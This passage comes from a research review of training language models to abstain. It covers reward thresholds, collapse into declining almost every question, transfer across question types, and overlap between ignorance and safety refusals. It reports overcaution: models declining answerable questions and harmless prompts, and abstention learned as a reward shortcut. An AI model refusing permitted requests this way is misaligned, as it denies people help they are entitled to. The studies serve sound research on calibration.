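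Other tests by Wei and colleagues support the idea that stale labels do harm, though the methods they compared also differ in other ways. These tests used Llama with retrieved documents and scored it by right answers minus wrong ones. In one, the researchers sampled 256 responses to each question before training, and gave the model an extra reward for abstaining on questions where all 256 had failed. This lowered its score on CRAG from 37.2 to 32.7. They suggest this happened because the list of unknown questions stayed fixed while the model's knowledge changed.

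In another test, training the model on a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses gave a score of 6.8. Collecting new responses after each round of training raised the score to 28.0 by the third round, but the score dropped to 19.0 in the fourth. TruthRL, which uses new responses throughout, scored 37.2.

### The reward for abstaining should set a threshold

In theory, a developer can control how cautious a model is by changing the reward for abstaining. Let p be the chance that the model's answer is right and r the reward for abstaining. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the expected reward for answering is

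p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Answering pays only if 2p − 1 > r, which means

p > (1 + r) / 2

A reward of −0.5 should therefore lead the model to answer whenever it has more than a 25% chance of being right. A reward of 0 should raise that threshold to 50%, and a reward of 0.5 to 75%.

Wei and colleagues tried these three rewards on Llama with retrieved documents. As expected, the model abstained more often as the reward rose, from 15.4% of CRAG questions at −0.5 to 24.0% at 0 and 33.7% at 0.5. Across that range, wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 15.8% of questions, and right answers fell from 57.7% to 50.5%.

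Zhang, Wang and colleagues found much less control when models answered from memory. They trained three models on each of three question sets with the same three rewards. In eight of the nine combinations, coverage varied by less than five percentage points across the rewards. The exception was Llama on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, where coverage changed in the wrong direction. The model answered 38.2% of questions when it lost half a point for abstaining and 45.5% when it gained half a point.

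Stable coverage alone does not show that the models failed to learn the threshold. If a model is almost certain to get some questions right and has almost no chance on the rest, thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75% all select the same questions. But with the reward of 0.5, a model should answer only when it has at least a 75% chance of being right, so no more than about 25% of its answers should be wrong. Risk was above 25% in six of the nine combinations and reached 38.8% in one, so the models either did not learn the threshold or misjudged their own chances.

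Tests of Qwen2.5-7B with a wider range of rewards for saying "I don't know" suggest a problem with the training itself. With a reward of −1, the same as for a wrong answer, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9, it should have abstained only when its chance of being right was below 5%, yet coverage dropped abruptly. Raising the reward from there to 0 made little further difference, and coverage sometimes rose when it should have fallen.

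GRPO's arithmetic may explain this jump. Suppose the model gives three wrong answers to a question and abstains twice. The abstentions' advantage is about 1.2 whether the reward for abstaining is −0.9 or 0.5, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. When a group contains only two kinds of response, all that matters is which kind has the higher reward. The exact reward for abstaining can affect training only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and with five responses per question, many groups will lack one of the three. It is unclear why coverage responded more in Wei and colleagues' test. Retrieved documents may have produced more groups with all three, but neither paper tests this.

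### How a model can stop answering questions it knows

*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more drastic failure, in which training leads a model to decline almost every question. The paper studies rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. Under this scheme, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). TruthRL's standard reward sets λ = 1, which makes the threshold 50%.

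Suppose λ is 4.5, which puts the threshold at 82%. Half the training questions are easy, and the model gets 90% of them right. The other half are hard, and it gets 20% right. Answering an easy question earns 0.45 points on average, while answering a hard one loses 3.4. The best policy is to answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones.

At the start of training, though, the model answers nearly everything and loses about 1.5 points per question. If its decisions depend partly on a general tendency to answer, training lowers that tendency, because the losses on hard questions are much larger than the gains on easy ones. The model then answers fewer of the easy questions too.

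Developers usually add a penalty, called a KL penalty, for moving too far from the original model, and one might expect it to prevent this. Che and colleagues show why it may not. In their analysis, the force that training applies to the decision to answer is

p(1 − p) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

Now p is the probability that the model answers at all, and m is the expected gain from answering. The term β(v − v₀) is the pull of the KL penalty, where v and v₀ are the log-odds of answering in the current and original models, and β is the penalty's strength. The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both terms, and it falls from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.0001 when it answers one time in 10,000. By then, the reward for answering easy questions and the penalty that should pull the model back both have almost no effect.

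A developer who tracks only the average reward would miss this, because the reward rises steadily from −1.5 towards 0 as the model stops answering. In simulations with these numbers and a strong confidence signal, the best policy answered 47% of questions, but the trained model answered none.

Che and colleagues then tested this on real models, using a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose points. The model had to choose with its first token whether to answer or refuse. On 500 held-out questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, it still got 94–97% right, so training had left its knowledge largely intact.

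In a control, the researchers removed the rewards for the hard questions and changed nothing else, and the median stayed at 1.000. This is good evidence that losses on hard questions had stopped the model from answering easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps. It began to answer again after about 6,000 steps, but the researchers ran this test only once.

GRPO can also distort the threshold. When a model rarely answers, a group usually contains at most one answer, and GRPO gives a wrong answer the same negative advantage regardless of the penalty's size. Che and colleagues prove that every penalty then acts like a penalty of 1. A developer who sets λ to 4.5 to get an 82% threshold would then get a 50% threshold, and training would encourage the model to answer questions it has, say, a 60% chance of getting right.

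These experiments show that a collapse can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training. The researchers chose questions to meet the conditions for a collapse, used models from one family, and did not test refusals in free-form text. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' tests on PopQA, answering every question would also have lost points, yet both Qwen models still answered about a fifth of them after TruthRL.

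Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoids collapse because its penalty for a wrong answer is only 1 and because curated questions or retrieved documents can make answering score better overall than declining. That fits Wei and colleagues' results with documents, where Llama gave more right answers than wrong ones even before training. But Wei and colleagues also report a collapse. When they replaced the grading model with a simple rule-based check, the trained model got 3.6% of questions wrong, almost none right, and declined the rest. A grader that rejects many right answers makes answering score worse than declining, even for a model that knows a lot.

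### Proposed repairs

Some standard remedies don't help. A bonus for varied behaviour also loses its effect as the probability of answering approaches zero. Another remedy is to discard groups in which every response earned the same reward and sample new groups, but Che and colleagues prove that this leaves the expected effect of the reward unchanged for a given number of responses.

Other researchers have changed the reward. KARL, which Che and colleagues mention among related methods, ties it to an estimate of what the model knows. UCPO gives adjustable credit for abstaining and ignores any group that doesn't contain both a right and a wrong answer. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' tests, Qwen models trained with UCPO were more willing to answer the questions they knew less about. Qwen2.5 answered 15% of Natural Questions with a risk of 27%, but 37% of PopQA with a risk of 61%. Qwen3 answered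 17% of Natural Questions with a risk of 35%, and 41% of PopQA with a risk of 72%. One possible reason is that a model gives no right answers to many obscure questions, so UCPO ignores those groups and never teaches the model to abstain on them.

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training altogether. The model answers every question and reports its confidence c, a number between 0 and 1, and the developer applies a threshold only after training. The reward is

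α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The last part is the Brier score, which is highest on average when the reported confidence equals the true chance of being right.

The first part is necessary because the Brier score alone can reward bad answers. If a model has a 40% chance of being right and reports 40%, its expected score is 0.76. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports 0%, it scores 1. Adding two points for each right answer (α = 2) raises the first score to 1.56 and leaves the second at 1, so the model does better by trying to answer correctly. With any α above 1, higher accuracy raises the expected score at every level of confidence.

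With α = 2, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% on the mixture of questions that had previously led it to withhold answers, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy in a single run. The researchers used a simple linear probe to read the confidence from the model's internal state, and did not test whether the model could state it in words. Their fix therefore resembles the accuracy training with a probe that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested.

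### Needless refusals and lost abilities

Some over-refusal comes from the prompt rather than from training. Che and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, without abstention training, attempted 91% of the questions it could answer, but only 51% when given the option to abstain. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, an instruction to say "I don't know" where appropriate reduced Llama 3's wrong answers on MMLU from 33.1% to 17.0%, but it also reduced right answers from 66.8% to 50.0%. The "I don't know" variant of R-Tuning caused a smaller loss of right answers. A fair test of abstention training should therefore give the original model the same option to abstain as the trained one. Otherwise, the test may attribute the prompt's effects on refusals and errors to training.

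Training on factual questions can also damage other abilities. Wei and colleagues took models trained on CRAG's factual questions and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before training, the model solved 83.0% of the problems and declined 0.7%. After R-Tuning, it solved only 2.4% and declined 91.3%, a change that a developer testing only factual questions would have missed.

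Abstention does not explain the whole loss, however. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same factual questions also cut the share of problems solved, to 16.3%, though that model never declined a problem. Both methods trained the model to reproduce short target answers. When the researchers instead trained it on reasoning it had written itself, some of which ended in "I don't know", it still solved 79.5% of the problems and declined 0.9%. The form of the training examples seems to have mattered more than whether they taught abstention.

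With TruthRL, the model did better still, solving 84.6% of the problems and declining 2.7%, while wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. This suggests that abstention training need not harm mathematical reasoning. But it is only one test, and it doesn't cover coding or creative work, where Yona and colleagues warn of losses.

Another way to protect a model's abilities is to make smaller changes to its training data. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026) starts from the same premise as R-Tuning, that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts encourages guessing. It compares methods that edit the training answers to remove individual claims the model doesn't already know, rather than labeling whole questions.

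In Recall Rewrite, their main method, a second model splits each training answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual claim. The original model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if the answers to at least two questions support it and the answers to no more than two contradict it. The second model then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains. For Qwen3-4B, about 79% of the factual claims counted as known.

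Becker and colleagues also tested UNIT-cut, an older and simpler method that removes claims that the model assigns a low probability. They trained Qwen3-4B on each version of the data and asked it for biographies of 500 people. The table shows how many claims in those biographies a fact-checking system could support from Wikipedia. The unsupported totals are approximate, calculated from the published percentages.

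| Training data | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 4 |
| UNIT-cut | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 252 |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three-quarters of the unsupported claims but also about half of the supported ones, mainly because the model refused to write half of the biographies. Almost all of those refusals were for people about whom the ordinarily fine-tuned model had fabricated claims. On a second test of 500 subjects from fields such as computing and geography, the model refused 55 times, including for some well-known subjects. A score that counts every refusal as fully accurate makes the method look better than it is. On the biographies, that score rose from 34% to 76%, while the share of claims that were supported rose from 36% to 56%.

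UNIT-cut reduced fabrication less, but the number of supported claims hardly changed on either test. Unsupported claims fell by about a third in the biographies and a quarter on the broader test. Becker and colleagues report that models trained on data edited this way largely kept their general abilities.

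## Whether trained abstention carries over to new subjects and question types

Most of the training methods described so far teach a model to decline factual questions it would get wrong, and researchers mostly tested them on questions of the same kind. But people also ask questions that no one could answer as worded, because a detail is missing or a premise is false. If abstention is a single skill, a model that learns it on one kind of question should use it on the others too. Otherwise, developers may have to train each kind of abstention separately.

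### Six reasons to abstain

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. They grouped the unanswerable questions by the reason a model should abstain:

- **Unknown answer:** no one has an agreed answer, and more detail wouldn't help.
- **False premise:** the question assumes something untrue.
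- **Stale information:** the answer may have changed since the model's training.
- **Subjective question:** the answer depends on personal views or experience.
- **Missing context:** the situation described lacks a necessary fact. For example, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight.
- **Unclear intent:** the question has several possible meanings.

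They counted any response that withheld a definitive answer as an abstention, including one that asked for the missing detail. A second model classified the responses, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

How well models abstained varied widely between datasets. They were almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers, but almost never abstained on MediQ, a medical set with missing context. Larger models were hardly better on average, even when Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters were compared. More accurate models abstained more often on maths problems with missing information, but less often on questions whose answers had changed since training.

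Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a series of Tülu 3 models, whose developers had released a version after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and then training on human preferences raised abstention for most of the six reasons, but lowered it for questions with missing context. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few such questions. The result is good evidence that abstention is not a single skill, since the same training improved it in some cases and worsened it in others.

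### Models that notice a problem and answer anyway

The last stage of Tülu's training, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, made abstention worse. To see whether this was typical of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, a 70-billion-parameter Llama and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less often on unanswerable questions. They did worse even in maths and science, the subjects their training had emphasized.

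The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

To abstain well, a model must tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones and then decline to answer them. Models can become more likely to decline without any training. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt describing when a model should not answer, both reasoning and ordinary models abstained more, and the share of abstentions that were needless did not rise significantly.

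### Training on dates, testing on other subjects

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested transfer directly in *When Silence Is Golden*. They trained Qwen2.5 models on TimeQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time, each with a long passage. One question asks who Anna Karina's husband was from 1966 to 1967. GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, but the dataset lists him as her husband only from 1968, so the right response was "No Answer".

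They then tested the models on three datasets that don't depend on dates. SQuAD v2 asks questions about Wikipedia passages, and 1,531 of the 3,000 questions in their sample had no answer. The other two are multiple-choice. MMLU has exam questions, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. To create unanswerable questions, the researchers removed the right option from 12% of each set, or 240 questions. They removed a wrong option from each remaining question, so that all had three choices.

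The table shows how many times each model abstained correctly and wrongly. All the trained versions learned from TimeQA's easier questions.

| | SQuAD v2: correct | wrong | MMLU: correct | wrong | HellaSwag: correct | wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 193 | 19 | 17 | 60 | 7 | 44 |
| 7B, supervised | 1,062 | 330 | 42 | 92 | 33 | 134 |
| 1.5B, before training | 1,266 | 1,047 | 18 | 103 | 36 | 267 |
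| 1.5B, supervised | 1,052 | 665 | 28 | 133 | 43 | 161 |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

After supervised training, the 7B model declined to answer 69% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD, up from 13%, but it also declined 22% of the answerable ones, up from 1%. On the multiple-choice tests, which are less similar to TimeQA than SQuAD is, the model still failed to decline more than 80% of the unanswerable questions.

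Reinforcement learning cut the 1.5B model's correct abstentions on SQuAD from 1,266 to 11, but little skill was lost, because the model was already poor at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones. Before training, it declined 83% of the unanswerable questions and 71% of the answerable ones. Afterward, it answered almost everything.

A measure from signal detection theory, d′, helps separate recognition from willingness:

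d′ = z(share of unanswerable questions declined) − z(share of answerable questions declined)

Here z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A model that declines both kinds of question equally often has a d′ of 0, whether it declines 5% of them or 95%. If the model's internal signal of whether a question is answerable follows a normal curve of the same width for each kind, as is usually assumed, d′ rises only when the model gets better at telling the two kinds apart.

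On SQuAD, the 7B model's d′, calculated from the counts, rose from 1.1 to 1.3 with supervised training. This is a slight improvement in recognition, so most of the increase from 193 to 1,062 correct abstentions reflects greater willingness to decline. Recognition also improved slightly on MMLU, where d′ rose from 0.4 to 0.7, and on HellaSwag, where it rose from 0.1 to 0.3. The 1.5B model's d′ on SQuAD rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with supervised training. It was about 0.3 after reinforcement learning, though 15 abstentions are too few for a precise estimate.

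Zhou and colleagues conclude that abstention is hard to generalize to new domains. Their results support this for recognizing when to abstain. The effect of training on willingness to abstain did carry over, but it made one model more willing and the other less.

### The share of unanswerable training questions

Only 12.4% of TimeQA's easier training questions are unanswerable. After reinforcement learning on these questions, the 1.5B model declined 123 of the 322 unanswerable questions in TimeQA's own test set and wrongly declined 228 of the 2,544 answerable ones. Zhou and colleagues describe this model as largely ignoring abstention. This slightly overstates the problem, because although the model missed 62% of the unanswerable questions, its d′ of about 1.0 means it had some ability to distinguish them from answerable ones.

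They then raised the unanswerable share of the training questions to 50%, and the model declined every test question. This was correct for the 322 unanswerable questions, but those made up only 11% of the test, so the share of all questions it handled correctly fell from 43% to 11%.

The rewards help explain this collapse. Leaving aside a small bonus for formatting, a correct "No Answer" earned 1 point, an exactly right answer earned 2, and a partly right answer earned something in between or less. Abstaining on an answerable question earned nothing, and so did answering an unanswerable one. If a share u of the questions is unanswerable, a model that always abstains earns u points per question. A model that always answers does better only if its average reward on the answerable questions is more than

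u / (1 − u)

When 12.4% of the questions are unanswerable, that threshold is 0.14 points, which even a weak model can reach with partly right answers. At 50%, it rises to 1 point, so a model that is often wrong scores higher by never answering than by always answering. Zhou and colleagues similarly describe abstention as a shortcut that a model can learn faster than answering. They tested only these two shares, so a share in between might work better.

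### Unanswerable maths problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, got much more encouraging results from a similar share. They used reinforcement learning to train four models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Ordinary training of this kind made the models abstain less often. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on the unanswerable problems in UMWP, a set of maths word problems, fell from 30% to 8%.

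The researchers then repeated the training after replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions. Another model, o3-mini, created these versions, for instance by deleting a necessary number. The trained models earned a point for solving an answerable problem or for replying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and nothing otherwise.

The table compares ordinary training with training on the 10% mix. SelfAware contains factual questions that have no answer, such as where all aliens are located, and GSM8K contains answerable school maths problems.

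| | UMWP: declined | SelfAware: declined | GSM8K: solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

In maths, the three larger models learned to tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones. They declined most of the unanswerable problems and still solved nearly as many of the answerable ones as before, although accuracy on AMC 23, a harder competition set, fell by 3 to 8 percentage points.

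The SelfAware results show that willingness to abstain spread from maths to factual questions. Shi and colleagues also conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge, and that this ability extends beyond maths. The results don't establish that, because the SelfAware test contained only unanswerable questions, and a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%. The tests with answerable questions were all in maths, so they would not have revealed such a habit.

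### Training on several subjects

*Abstain-R1* reports a fairer test of the same idea. It first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,600 examples from AbstentionBench's datasets, covering fields such as maths, medicine, ethics and reading comprehension. It then used reinforcement learning on the maths problems of Shi and colleagues, with about 30% unanswerable. The model earned 0.3 points for a correct abstention, plus 0.7 if it also identified what was missing, and lost a point for declining an answerable problem.

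On new questions from the same sources as its training data, the model declined 68.1% of the unanswerable ones, up from 9.4%, while needless abstentions rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%. Its training penalized needless abstention, and a version trained without that penalty declined 36.2% of the answerable questions.

The researchers also tested the model on two benchmarks not used in training. On Abstain-QA, the source of the Carnatic music questions mentioned earlier, the share of unanswerable questions the model declined rose from 30.0% to 40.1%. Needless abstentions rose from 15.3% to 16.8%, and accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. On SelfAware, the model declined 91.4% of the questions, up from 82.3%. Like Shi and colleagues, however, the researchers did not count needless abstentions on that benchmark.

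The Abstain-QA result is evidence of transfer, because the model declined many more unanswerable questions and hardly any more answerable ones. But its ability to tell the two apart improved much less than on familiar sources. Calculated from the published rates, d′ rose from 0.5 to 0.7 on Abstain-QA and from −0.4 to 1.3 on familiar sources.

### Learning caution from problems that are too hard

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained a model to abstain without showing it any deliberately unanswerable questions. Their method, GracefulRL, uses ordinary maths problems, some of which are too hard for the model. For each problem, it maximizes

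(1 − c) × log P(right) + c × log P(right or abstains)

where c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the model should avoid errors. The logarithm gives extra weight to right answers when they are rare, which helps prevent the collapse into constant abstention that Che and colleagues described. During training, a sentence at the end of each problem told the model how cautious to be, from "always attempt an answer" (c = 0) to "avoid guessing" (c = 0.8).

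When told to always answer, a 4-billion-parameter model gave wrong answers in 79.1% of its attempts at problems from AIME, a maths competition. The most cautious instruction cut this to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

Arora and colleagues then tested the model on 8,220 questions from AbstentionBench. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declines with the share of its abstentions that are warranted. Its average score rose from 0.472 with a mild instruction (c = 0.2) to 0.677 with the most cautious one. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of the same size, scored 0.590.

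This suggests that a model can apply caution learned on hard maths to other subjects, but indiscriminate abstention can also raise F1. Since 44.7% of the test questions were unanswerable, a model that declined every question would score about 0.62 on the combined set. The published scores are averages across datasets, so the comparison is only approximate, but the most cautious setting may not score much higher than a model that never answers.

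Some of the difference between the trained model and Qwen3-4B-Instruct may also come from their prompts. The trained model kept its training prompt, which included an invitation to say "I don't know" and an instruction on how careful to be, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct went through AbstentionBench's standard procedure. But the benchmark's scoring puts GracefulRL at a disadvantage, because it counts an abstention as an error if the question has an answer, even when the model could not have found it. GracefulRL's training teaches the model to abstain in those cases.

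### Improving recall instead of abstention

Another approach may transfer better because it doesn't depend on abstention. *Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PKUE, which trains a model to make better use of what it already knows. The model answers simple, precise factual questions and is then trained to prefer its better answers. The paper also introduces a set of 181,000 Chinese questions and answers covering 21 fields, for both training and testing.

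The PKUE paper reports consistent gains on other kinds of factual task, on general tasks and in another language. This supports the view that a fix for fabrication can generalize, but it is little evidence about whether abstention does, because PKUE targets facts the model has stored but fails to use. A model that lacks a fact still needs to abstain.

### Why the studies disagree

Model size may explain part of the disagreement. When about a tenth of the training questions were unanswerable, the 1.5B models in both Zhou's and Shi's experiments learned little that transferred, while Shi's 7B and 8B models changed a great deal. But when Shi and colleagues raised the share to 30%, their 1.5B model declined about 90% of unanswerable questions, so a small model may need more examples. Even at 50%, it solved about 43% of the answerable maths problems, down from a peak of about 49%, whereas Zhou's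 1.5B model stopped answering altogether, possibly because Shi's model specialised in maths and was working on maths, while Zhou's was a general model that had difficulty with long passages. Zhou and colleagues tested the transfer of reinforcement learning only at 1.5B, so their most negative result may not apply to larger models.

The prompt and output format also affect the results. The three studies that report transfer of abstention counted a trained model's response as an abstention only if it used the phrase from training, "I don't know". That favours the trained model, because an untrained one may express doubt in other words or may need the prompt to show that abstaining is an option. *Abstain-R1* reports that the untrained 3B model declined 9.4% of the unanswerable questions from familiar sources, but 59.2% when its prompt included five worked examples, one of them unanswerable.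 The trained model declined only slightly more, 68.1%, though it also abstained needlessly less often than the untrained model with examples. Format can't explain Zhou's reinforcement-learning result, however, because that model stopped abstaining even on SQuAD, the test most like its training.

The studies differ most clearly in whether researchers counted needless abstentions. The most impressive figures, 94% and 99% on SelfAware, come from a test that excluded them. When researchers counted them, the gains were smaller, as on Abstain-QA, or came with many more needless abstentions, as with Zhou's 7B model on SQuAD.

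Training on maths alone was enough to make models decline factual questions, while training across many fields only slightly improved recognition of unanswerable questions on Abstain-QA. Willingness to abstain seems to behave like a single general tendency that training or a prompt can raise or lower across subjects. Recognition seems closer to a set of separate skills, since noticing a missing number in a maths problem is different from noticing a false premise. A developer who wants a model to notice both problems should train and test it on both, and include answerable questions of each kind to catch needless abstentions.

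## How admitting ignorance and refusing for safety affect each other

Developers train models to decline questions they can't answer correctly and requests whose answers could cause harm. The results on maths and factual questions suggest that declining is a general tendency. If so, training a model to decline one kind of request should also affect how often it declines the other. Training it to admit ignorance might make it refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, and safety training might make it decline factual questions it could have answered.

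### What each kind of training does to the other

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured both effects by fine-tuning three open models for one kind of refusal at a time. They used Zhu and colleagues' CRaFT method to teach the models to admit ignorance. For safety, they used FalseReject, a training set meant to make models refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones that resemble them. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) gives examples of such harmless requests, including translating a text with sensitive phrasing and judging the sentiment of an inflammatory one.

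The table shows results per 100 questions on TriviaQA and per 100 harmless prompts from XSTest, which are worded to look dangerous.

| | TriviaQA: right | wrong | declined | XSTest, harmless: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 63.1 | 19.8 | 17.2 | 26.4 |
| after safety training | 48.5 | 19.2 | 32.3 | 12.4 |
| after "I don't know" training | 51.6 | 8.7 | 39.7 | 59.6 |
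| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 45.3 | 30.3 | 24.5 | 35.3 |
| after safety training | 39.5 | 20.6 | 40.0 | 20.4 |
| after "I don't know" training | 43.8 | 11.0 | 45.2 | 54.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, before training | 68.2 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 82.8 |
| after safety training | 45.5 | 12.6 | 41.9 | 79.6 |
| after "I don't know" training | 53.3 | 9.2 | 37.5 | 68.6 |

Safety training made all three models decline far more trivia questions, and the extra refusals were poorly chosen. Llama gave 14.6 fewer right answers per 100 questions but only 0.6 fewer wrong ones, so the share of its answers that were wrong rose from 24% to 28%. For Gemma, that share stayed at about 22%, as it would have if the model had withheld answers at random. Only Qwen's answers became more reliable, with the share that were wrong falling from 40% to 34%.

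The same training reduced refusals of the harmless XSTest prompts in every model. A developer who checked for over-refusal only with such prompts would have concluded that the problem had shrunk.

Son and colleagues compared each model with itself before training, so the safety training caused these changes. But learning to refuse may not explain all of them. Gemma's score on MMLU fell from 71% to 57%, so fine-tuning may have damaged its general abilities too. A version trained on similar data without refusals would have helped separate the two effects.

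Training models to say "I don't know" also affected how often they refused for safety. The models refused 10 to 13 percentage points more of the harmful instructions in the AdvBench test. But Llama also refused more than twice as many of the harmless prompts in XSTest, and Qwen's refusals of these prompts rose by more than half. Gemma refused fewer, though it had refused 83% of them before the training.

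When the researchers used both kinds of training, the order made a large difference. Models given "I don't know" training first and safety training second refused between 15% and 32% of the harmless XSTest prompts, while those trained in the opposite order refused between 66% and 84%. Son and colleagues suggest that safety training, when it comes first, suppresses responses broadly before the model can learn to be selective. It may also be that FalseReject corrects needless refusals and works best when no later training undoes that correction.

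Gemma did especially well when safety training came second. Its wrong answers on TriviaQA fell from 19.6% to 8.8% of questions, while its right answers barely changed. A model can therefore learn both kinds of refusal without losing many correct answers, although Son and colleagues chose the training order using the same tests.

Safety training can also lead to false answers instead of refusals. An analysis in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread examined multiple-choice questions that follow a statement of harmful intent. The model often picked a wrong option, which the analysis links to an internal feature that is normally active when the model detects harm and offers a safer alternative. Someone who saw only the chosen option could wrongly conclude that the model didn't know the answer.

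### What the two refusals share

To find out why the two kinds of training interact, Son and colleagues compared the models' internal activations on 213 sets of four prompts. Each set keeps the topic and wording nearly constant. In one example, all four prompts ask how to find a phone number:

- **Unknown:** a character in a novel that doesn't exist.
- **Harmful:** a named private person in the user's apartment building.
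- **Answerable, paired with the unknown prompt:** the Library of Congress.
- **Answerable, paired with the harmful prompt:** the building's management office.

The researchers kept a set only if all six models, the three originals and their trained versions, declined the first two prompts and answered the others. They then subtracted the activations for each answerable prompt from those for its refused partner and averaged the differences:

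refusal direction = average of (activations on refused prompt − activations on answerable partner)

The subtraction removes much of what comes from the topic and gives one direction for ignorance and one for safety. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity (1 means identical, 0 means unrelated) ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across the six models.

A probe trained only to distinguish harmful prompts from their answerable counterparts also distinguished the unknown prompts from theirs with 80–86% accuracy. A probe trained on the unknown prompts was only 58–63% accurate on the harmful ones, where guessing would give 50%. The internal signals for the two kinds of refusal became less alike in the last layers. When the researchers translated the signals into words, the shared part corresponded to words such as "sorry", and the safety part to words such as "illegal"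 and "privacy".

Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. When they added either direction to the activations, the models refused prompts they would normally answer, strongly in Llama and weakly in Gemma. This shows that the directions can cause refusals. The evidence that the commitment comes before the reason is weaker, because it rests mainly on the layers where the signals appear.

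The matched prompts may also exaggerate the overlap. Many of the unknown prompts come from sensitive categories, such as personal data, surveillance and forged documents, and merely replace the real target with an invented one. A model might decline to find a fictional person's phone number partly because it treats phone numbers as private.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, used ordinary factual questions about invented people and things, and found much less similarity between the ignorance and safety directions than Son did. In Qwen3-4B, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.19, still well above the roughly 0.02 expected of random directions. The comparison with Son's figures is rough because the model was different and Itai and colleagues took their two directions from different layers.

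Even this small overlap affected the model's behaviour. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the safety direction, the model abstained less often on questions about invented subjects. It had replied that it didn't recall a made-up film character, but after the change it named an actress who had supposedly played the role. Subtracting random directions of the same strength had no clear effect, which is good evidence that weakening safety refusal can cause fabrication. Changing the ignorance direction also altered the model's refusals of harmful requests.

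But some parts of refusal are separate. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Adding the direction for almost any of these kinds at the chosen strength made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless prompts. The choice of direction mainly changed how the models explained their refusals. Removing the safety direction was more selective. The models still refused about 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, impossible to determine or beyond their capabilities. None of the 11 kinds isolates missing factual knowledge, so this is only indirect evidence about ignorance.

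The two kinds of refusal also seem to have different triggers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that a model declined factual questions by default, and that features for familiar names switched this default off. If those features activate for a name the model barely knows, it can fabricate an answer. They confirmed this by changing the features, which produced both refusals and fabrications. They also found evidence that the model forms a general feature for harmful requests during fine-tuning. A developer might therefore do better to adjust how a model detects ignorance than to make it refuse more in general.

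### When truthfulness fixes weaken safety refusals

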